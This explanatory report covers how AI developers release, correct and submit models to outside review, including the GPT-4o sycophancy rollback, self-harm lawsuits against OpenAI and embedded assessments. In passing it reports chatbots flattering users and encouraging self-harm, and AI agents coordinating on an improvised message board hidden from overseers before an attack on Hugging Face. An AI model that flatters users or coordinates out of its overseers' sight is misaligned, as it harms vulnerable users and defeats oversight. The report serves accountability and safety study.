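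The rules also apply only to the service, not to someone in another country who downloads the weights. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to discuss subjects the Chinese government censors. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged this limit in a paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. They rated the model's safety without filters as moderate, roughly level with an older OpenAI model, and better with the filters from DeepSeek's own service. They warned that people who download the model can train its protections away.

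Mistral, in Paris, began with even fewer constraints. In September 2023 it published its first model through a download link on X, and it described the chat version as having no moderation mechanism. The company later added a moderation tool for business customers. During the negotiations over the EU's AI law, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that governments should regulate the products people build with models. He said the makers of those products would then demand reliable models and filters, and developers would compete to supply them.

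This division of labour makes sense for a bank's chatbot, because the bank knows its customers and has a reputation to protect. It works less well for a hobbyist who downloads a model, has no regulator and may not want a filter. The Future of Life Institute also found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier models, so the company's silence about severe harms seems to reflect its opinion of them.

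European law has nevertheless moved Mistral somewhat closer to institutional review. By signing the code of practice, Mistral agreed to assign responsibility for severe risks, base its decisions about advanced models on whether those risks are acceptable, and report its reasons to the EU's AI Office. The Office may therefore know much more about Mistral's procedures than the public does.

### Publishing weights as a decision about safety

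Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up nearly all control over the model. If xAI had published the weights of its image tool in December, it could not have intervened as it did on 9 and 14 January.

Whether a developer should publish a model's weights depends on how much that model adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They found too little evidence to judge the added danger of open models for most kinds of misuse, but considered it substantial for sexual images of real people. A small open model that writes mediocre code adds almost nothing to what criminals can already do, and thousands of researchers and small companies may benefit from it.

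The comparison should cover future capabilities, though, because the weights will remain available as users find better ways to use them. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by offering a model as a service for several months, watching how people misuse it, and only then deciding whether to release the weights. xAI publishes older versions of Grok, so it has the chance to do this, whether or not it does. Meta has also become more selective. Mark Zuckerberg, long a prominent advocate of open models, wrote in July 2025 that the company would be "careful about what we choose to open source".

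### The case for few constraints

Wide access lets many more people look for faults. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may study their unreleased models and can exclude critics. Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, repeat a published test or check whether a claimed safeguard works, and the developer cannot withdraw permission. Grok's public replies had some of the same advantage. Users exposed the May and July failures within hours, whereas the same answers given in private might have continued for weeks.

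Access to a model's weights also protects people from the developer and from governments. When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, every customer lost the model. No one could have cut off a hospital running DeepSeek's weights on its own machines in this way.

Another argument concerns who should decide what adults may read or make. A few companies in California, without a mandate, set rules that affect hundreds of millions of people, and they often get them wrong, as Anthropic did with the biology filters it later loosened and with Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research. Perplexity's version of R1, retrained to remove DeepSeek's censorship, supports this argument more strongly than anything in California. The same kind of retraining removes a model's refusals, and if only developers could adjust their models, DeepSeek's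 censorship would have stayed in place.

Supporters of light governance would instead hold the user responsible. They point out that courts punish a forger rather than the company that made the printer, because millions of people use printers honestly and the company cannot supervise them. They also argue that a developer that tries to prevent every crime has to treat each customer as a suspect and keep records of private conversations.

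Zuckerberg adds that competition and legal liability already reward safety. A company whose model leaks secrets or gives dangerous advice will lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has good reasons to be careful without oversight from an official or a committee. He also thinks reviewers overlook the downsides of caution. In a 2026 essay, he rejected review before release and warned that delaying a model "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). He would rather have companies give the government partly trained models, and staff to explain them, while training continues. Officials would then learn about dangers earlier than they would from a final review, and the launch would not be delayed.

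### People who never chose the product

Releasing a model with few constraints works best when its users are the ones who bear the risk. The women and children in Grok's pictures had not consented to them. Many had probably never used Grok, and they could not protect themselves by choosing a safer chatbot.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that about one in six of the women were depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. That count includes old search results and pages that advertise "nudifier" tools next to a politician's portrait. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. Still, a politician can end up on such a site without ever having used an AI model. The researchers object that European rules apply only after the harm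 is done and depend on victims to find and report the images. They want the EU's new ban on nudifier apps, which took effect in early December 2026, to also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

Competition does little for these people, because they are not customers, and it may even work against them. Virginia's attorney general alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users for a product that lagged behind its rivals. If that is true, competition rewarded the company for being less safe, since the users it attracted wanted what the safeguards would have blocked. Zuckerberg's argument is much stronger for harms that buyers suffer themselves, such as a leak of a company's secrets.

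The comparison with printers also fails when the product creates most of the content. Grok produced the images itself, in seconds, for anyone who asked. Prosecutors would have to identify each user, often in another country, whereas xAI could have blocked the request for everyone, so the developer may also be at fault even when the users are guilty.

Outside scrutiny is similarly limited. It finds faults quickly when the output is public, but only after they have affected someone. xAI acknowledged in its 2025 frameworks that people mostly use AI in private, where outsiders cannot report what goes wrong. If researchers discover a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, they can publish a warning, but the model will remain on every computer that has a copy. Anyone who can remove a censor's restrictions from open weights can also remove the refusals about pathogens, and no developer has found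 a way to publish weights that allow only the first change.

Liability gives developers some reason to be careful. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexual images, according to *SpaceX Lists Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as Regulatory Risk in IPO Filing*. But Virginia and Oregon sued more than ten months after the images appeared, and a judgment may take years. In that time a company can release several generations of models, and the victims' pictures continue to circulate. Holding anyone liable is harder still when strangers have modified an open-weight model and passed it on, since the developer can reasonably say that the model no longer resembles the one it published. And the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent could lead to damages greater than everything the company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would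 deter it much less than the harm would justify.

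## How developers correct models after release

Complaints, automated monitoring and journalists' questions usually alert a developer to a model's mistakes sooner than lawsuits, which come months or years late. The developer then has to decide what to do about a model that millions of people are already using. Developers with strict reviews before launch face this decision too, because no set of tests covers everything people will ask.

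### From a complaint to a new launch rule

Correction starts when someone notices a problem (detection). Staff then establish whether it is real and whose job it is (triage), decide how serious it is, limit the harm (containment) and look for the cause. Finally, the company changes its tests or launch rules to stop the next model with the same fault, which is the easiest step to skip because the complaints have stopped by then.

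A company that runs the model on its own computers can contain a problem in several ways. The mildest are to rewrite the system prompt or tighten a filter. Removing a feature works at once but also takes it away from everyone who used it properly. A rollback undoes a bad update but also discards any improvements it made. The most drastic is to withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government's order.

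OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework outlines the company's written procedure, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a support ticket, a regulator or the press. Staff determine whether the event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is, then notify the relevant teams. Response teams contain the problem and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. Afterwards, OpenAI works on longer-term solutions and checks whether it must report the incident to the authorities. It may also hold a retrospective, if it seems necessary, to record lessons and unfinished tasks.

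An incident can also lead a developer to reconsider its decision to release a model. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI promises to reassess the risks and update the model's safety report if a serious incident materially undermines its reasons for accepting those risks. A chatbot that flatters its users would probably not meet this condition, because OpenAI's framework deals with severe risks.

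The response depends largely on how severe staff judge an incident to be, and the harm already done is a poor guide. If a model gives someone usable instructions for a weapon, the company should treat it as an emergency even if nobody has acted on them. Several minor incidents may deserve more attention than a single serious one if they share a cause. OpenAI's outline does not explain how the company weighs these factors.

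Triage can fail even when detection works. One OpenAI team noticed the agents' improvised message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with the server crash in July did not know about the board, so they repaired the damage and let the evaluations resume. The crash may have looked like a matter only for OpenAI's separate cybersecurity response plan. In August the company promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

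### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-documented correction followed an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and praise them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on measures such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. For this update, the company added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting flattery.

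For example, suppose an honest answer gets 8 points on the main score and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If the main score counts for 90 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If it counts for only 60 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, and training will push the model towards flattery.

The update also included fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Such combined effects are hard to catch if staff test changes one at a time.

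OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, and the automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it. But no launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

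Experienced employees also spend time talking to each new model. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good figures than to the unease of these experts, who could not point to a failed test. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because, like the new training score, it depended heavily on whether users liked the answers. That made it badly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please them. The experts' impressions were vaguer, but they were the only pre-launch results that gave any sign of the problem.

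OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon reported that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Staff changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced much of the effect, and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

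The programmer Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, compared the detailed account of 2 May to a good post-mortem of a technical outage. In that account, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is experts' impressions. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update because it expected users to notice little difference.

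These rules fill a gap in the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews minor updates only when they bring certain gains in ability. A more flattering personality is unlikely to count as one, so the group would probably not have reviewed the April update. OpenAI did not name the person or body that would have to approve a model's behaviour. The experts can now cite a rule, but someone who trusted the figures could still prevail over them.

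### Self-harm and delusions

The April problem became public within a weekend because users could recognise it from a single answer and post that answer online. Harm that develops over months of private conversation is much harder for outsiders to detect.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not intervene. OpenAI denies responsibility and said in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its protections.

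If the parents are right about the flagged messages, OpenAI had already detected the danger but had no effective procedure for acting on it. The rollback would not have helped Adam, because he died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Tests of a few short exchanges would miss this weakness.

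OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025. Its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that parents can link their account to a teenager's, with the teenager's permission, and set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. If the company's systems and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, it may notify the parents. OpenAI had also begun passing conversations that showed acute distress to models it considered better at handling them. In October, about six months after Adam's death, it said it would also change its review process by adding emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for new models.

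OpenAI followed with ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for 13- to 17-year-olds, on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age in that range or if its age-prediction system estimates that they are under 18. Ortutay (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* that it restricts content about suicide and self-harm as well as romantic or sexual chats. A year earlier, researchers posing as vulnerable teenagers had found that ChatGPT usually warned them about risky behaviour but went on to give detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury.

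Outsiders soon tested the new version. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, covers more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual role-play. But no parent account received an alert when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18 and found that some protections had become worse. It worries about false confidence, and with good reason, because a parent waiting for an alert may watch the child less closely.

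By then OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A Californian man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A Canadian mother is suing over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, filed another case in October over the death of a 15-year-old. The group expects its new cases to join a proceeding that already combines many of the Californian suits.

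Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of deception. They say it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. They cite dangerous medical advice, support for delusions, help with violence and suicide, and protections that users can easily get round. They treat sycophancy as a way of keeping people hooked, whereas OpenAI describes it as a training mistake. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

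The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the entire industry.

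Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all the incidents in the state suits may date from before the teenage version appeared. Later protections are a weak defence against the charge that OpenAI misled parents earlier, but they could persuade a court not to order further changes. On whether further changes are needed, the institute's failed alerts may matter more than OpenAI's stated intentions. The states also have a recent precedent, since Meta agreed in August 2026 to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state.

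### Corrections at Google, Anthropic and Meta

Google offered its small Gemma models for download and in AI Studio, a website where programmers try out Google's models. On 30 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google's chief executive that Gemma had generated a false rape allegation against her. Within about two days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available to programmers in other ways. The company said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer product.

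Google changed who could easily access the model, but not the model itself. This was a reasonable first response because small models often invent facts, and no quick fix would have stopped that. But anyone who already had the weights could keep using them, and Google is not known to have changed its reviews afterwards. Before adding a model to a public website, reviewers could ask whether visitors will mistake it for a source of facts.

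In September 2025 Anthropic published a post-mortem of three faults in the systems that ran Claude, which had reduced the quality of its answers. The first began on 5 August and sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It initially affected less than 1 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change made it worse, and in the worst hour on 31 August it affected 16 percent. Two more appeared on 25 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

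Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated errors. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had trouble finding examples. Anthropic began reversing the faulty changes on 2 September and finished most of the repairs by the middle of the month. It also promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the systems customers use, since a model that passes every test before launch can still go wrong because of the machines that run it. Such a fault can also disable a safeguard, as happened on the platforms Anthropic's contractors used, where nobody noticed for eleven months.

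In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's testing manufactured, but blocked those accounts from sexual role-play with its main assistant. Its written standards still permitted romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages only after Reuters asked about them in August.

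Two weeks after Reuters published its report, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and would limit which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced that parents would be able to switch off private chats with the characters. In January 2026 it decided to block teenagers from all the characters until a new version was ready. The April correction had addressed the behaviour the newspaper described but not the rules that staff used to train and judge the chatbots, so Meta had to correct the same kind of problem again four months later.

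### How long the corrections took

| Case | Who noticed first | Time until the company recognised the problem | Time from then to a fix | Did the fix reach the review process? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattering update | Some expert testers had doubts before launch; then users | 3 days from the start of release | About 2 days | Yes, OpenAI changed its launch rules |
| ChatGPT and self-harm | OpenAI's own systems, according to the Raines | Unclear, but probably months | 1 month from the lawsuit to parental controls; nearly 12 to the teenage version | Yes, through new standard tests |
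| Gemma in AI Studio | People it falsely accused | Probably months | About 2 days after the senator's letter | Not publicly known |
| Anthropic's three faults | Users | About 3 weeks for the first fault | Roughly 1 to 3 weeks | Yes, through tests on live systems |
| Meta's chatbots and minors | Journalists, in public | Unclear | 2 weeks from Reuters' report to interim limits; 5 months to the block on AI characters | Meta changed its standards; any change to how it approves them is unknown |

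These response times are only roughly comparable, because outsiders rarely know when a company first learned of a problem. Still, a company can act within days when it can restore an earlier version or remove the product. OpenAI had an older GPT-4o ready for the rollback, but no earlier version was known to handle suicidal teenagers well in long conversations, so it had to build and test new protections.

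A quick fix does not show that the company has dealt with the cause. xAI switched off Grok's replies about 16 hours after its July 2025 update, faster than OpenAI dealt with sycophancy, but xAI's repairs after the May incident had not prevented the July one. OpenAI took longer to change its launch rules than to roll back its update, but the new rules will probably matter more, provided staff follow them the next time user ratings look good.

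Users, journalists and a senator detected many of the problems in these cases. Companies could make problems easier to detect by sending complaints about model behaviour to the people who approve launches, not only to customer support. They could also look more closely at warnings they already have. OpenAI's expert testers and, if the Raines are right, its classifiers picked up signs of trouble before the public did.

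### When a company can afford to learn from a release

OpenAI argues that tests will never catch everything and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. The April update supports this argument, because users noticed the model's flattery within days, and staff could have spent another month on the same tests without finding it. The flattery did little harm to most users and OpenAI could restore the old version, so delaying a release for a long review may be worse than letting through an error of this kind.

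A small trial is less useful for detecting rare dangers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the company tested an update on 50,000 people for a week, about 75 of them would have such a conversation. If each had only one, and the update badly mishandled one such conversation in 100, there would be a 47 percent chance (0.99^75) that the fault never appeared in the trial. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at that time, the same fault would affect about 12,000 people a week.

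User ratings might not reveal the harm, because someone whose delusion the model confirms may well press the thumbs-up button, and the company would then record a harmful conversation as a success. An optional trial has a similar weakness, because the people who volunteer to test a chatbot are probably not those most at risk from it. Learning from a release depends on whether the people affected can recognise and report the harm.

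Correcting a model after release also depends on being able to undo the harm. A rollback cannot bring back someone who has died, recover instructions that a user has copied, or change copies of an open-weight model. For such dangers, the company needs evidence from tests before release, even though the tests are slow and imperfect. For self-harm, that means simulating long conversations in which the user gradually becomes more distressed, and having experts on suicide read them in full.

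Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because people keep using the old model while they wait for a better one. If a new version of ChatGPT handles suicidal users better, every extra month of review leaves them with the worse version. Reviewers should therefore compare the new model with the one it will replace, and release it quickly if it is clearly safer for the people most at risk. The argument is much weaker for a new feature, such as a companion character, because nobody depends on it yet. A company can offer it to adults first and keep teenagers out until it has evidence that they will be safe. Meta eventually kept teenagers away from its AI characters while it built a new version. If it had done so at the start, it would have lost some teenage users for a few months, but it would not have had to learn about the danger from journalists.

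## Outside assessors, government testing and law

Journalists usually see a model only after its release, with the same access as any customer. Outside assessors and officials can examine it earlier and more closely if the developer allows it or a law requires it.

| Check | Who chooses the assessor | Access | What the assessor may publish | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testing | The developer | Usually a nearly finished model | Results, after the developer has checked them for secrets | None |
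| Review of a risk report | The developer; at Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The full report and answers to questions | A verdict, without confidential details | None |
| Assessors inside the company | The developer | Selected models, records and employees | A report, after redactions | None |
| Voluntary government testing | The government, once the developer submits a model | What the developer supplies | Varies | None |
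| Legal duties | Varies; Illinois requires independent auditors from 2028 | Documents and incident reports that the law requires | Varies | Mostly fines; the EU can also order a withdrawal |
| Government order | Officials, who may not use an assessor at all | None required | Officials may not explain the order | Immediate |

Better access has not given outside assessors more power. Those who have seen most of a developer's internal evidence cannot block a model's release or shut it down, whereas the US government shut down a model in June 2026 without a systematic evaluation.

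### Tests before release

OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups tested how well the model worked alone for long periods, whether it deceived its overseers, and how much it could help with laboratory work and hacking. OpenAI offers to pay testers regardless of what they find, and checks their reports for confidential material before publication. The results supplement the company's own tests under the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI doesn't have to act on them.

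Such tests usually come late. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) repeats METR's warning about internal use and adds that many risks depend on the developer's monitors and procedures, which a tester who has only the model cannot examine. Apollo would get more work if developers accepted this argument, but the events of July support it.

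METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a broader assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a launch is approaching.

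### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic gives outside reviewers the Risk Report with only legally necessary cuts and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers have to protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. They also assess whether Anthropic's cuts to the public version were reasonable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures worked.

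In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of one section of the February report. In that section, Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR was reassured by its own tests of the model and by the fact that, since the model's release, no one had publicly reported it automating an important field. METR also reviewed the changes Anthropic then planned to make to the report. Although the review didn't stop anything, it led Anthropic to correct an argument that had passed its internal checks.

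METR went much further that autumn, spending 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to the models or to internal systems, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Using the central estimate, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

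This estimate bears on whether Anthropic's own policy requires an outside review. Anthropic must arrange one if the Trust asks. Otherwise a review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, for instance because AI has doubled the rate of progress, and the public report omits important information. METR's estimate is close to that threshold, and its range extends well to either side. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. Unless the Trust asks for a review, Anthropic therefore decides whether it must accept one, even though METR is less sure than Anthropic about whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic let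 METR in voluntarily, which deserves some credit, but it could decline next time if the Trust did not insist.

Readers of METR's work also have to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, since a safety review shouldn't teach developers how to speed up AI research, but readers can't check whether it justified each cut.

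Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) highlights some less prominent details in METR's account. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions might affect its own future access. Even unpaid reviewers therefore have a reason to soften their criticism if they depend on a company for access.

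### Assessors inside OpenAI

Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and then, in September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,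 thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is hard to see why it should count as an independent check.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that, for six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, selected alignment tests, many records of earlier training runs and OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

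That last restriction is serious because the Hugging Face incident involved unreleased models. However, the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it. The committee depends heavily on what management tells it, so an outside report that management cannot shorten could be more useful to it than the public version will be to everyone else.

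OpenAI's terms restrict publication of what assessors learn in conversation more than publication of what they measure. Apollo cannot publish what it learned in conversation with an employee unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that principles OpenAI published in September also give a developer time to fix a problem before an assessor reveals it. Security researchers commonly give software companies such a delay, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers.

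Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

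OpenAI has a legitimate reason for some of the limits, because Slack contains customers' information and research secrets, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. But if an assessor could have read internal messages, or if any worried employee could have approached them, they would have had a fair chance of connecting the agents' improvised message board with the server crash in July. Under the November terms, an assessor could easily spend months inside the company without hearing about the message board.

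### Voluntary government testing

In the United States, developers can submit a model for testing before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 left this testing voluntary. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory testing, says that CAISI cannot block a launch and that its $15 million budget is too small for systematic assessment. The memo calls on Congress to raise the budget to at least $100 million a year.

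Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that private assessors find hard to get, but they still depend on what the developer gives them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards in April 2026. A tester with legal powers could have insisted that OpenAI show it the final version before launch.

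### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government's order of 12 June 2026 had far more force and led Anthropic to shut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Officials used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, and Anthropic presumably could not quickly check each customer's nationality.

Sexton writes that the order followed a report from another company, not a systematic evaluation. The company had found a way past Fable 5's filters and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. Sexton cites a *Wall Street Journal* headline that traces the crackdown to talks between officials and the chief executive of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and develops competing models. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order,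 with an additional classifier.

Officials may sometimes have to act before an evaluation is complete, and a suspension is easier to reverse than a cyberattack. But Sexton points out that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and faced no such order. He suspects, without proof, that Anthropic's poor relations with the Department of War played a part. Without published reasons, the government cannot easily rebut that suspicion, and other developers cannot tell how to avoid the same treatment.

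The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would connect such orders to evidence. Licensed private auditors would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend a model, even during development. Developers would pay the auditors, which would give the auditors a reason to be lenient. Sexton also objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide before launch whether a model is safe to release.

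### The Joint Commitment and a private standards body

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough authority, accept outside assessments, and have an independent committee of the board review progress. Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek did not sign. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and it was Trump who described the commitments as "morally binding".

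xAI's framework names nobody who approves a release, so a board committee of this kind would be a real change if the company creates one. OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as a way to keep the commitment. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention the stronger promise Altman made earlier in September. A vague joint promise can bring a reluctant company up to a minimum standard, but can also give a more ambitious company an easier standard to meet.

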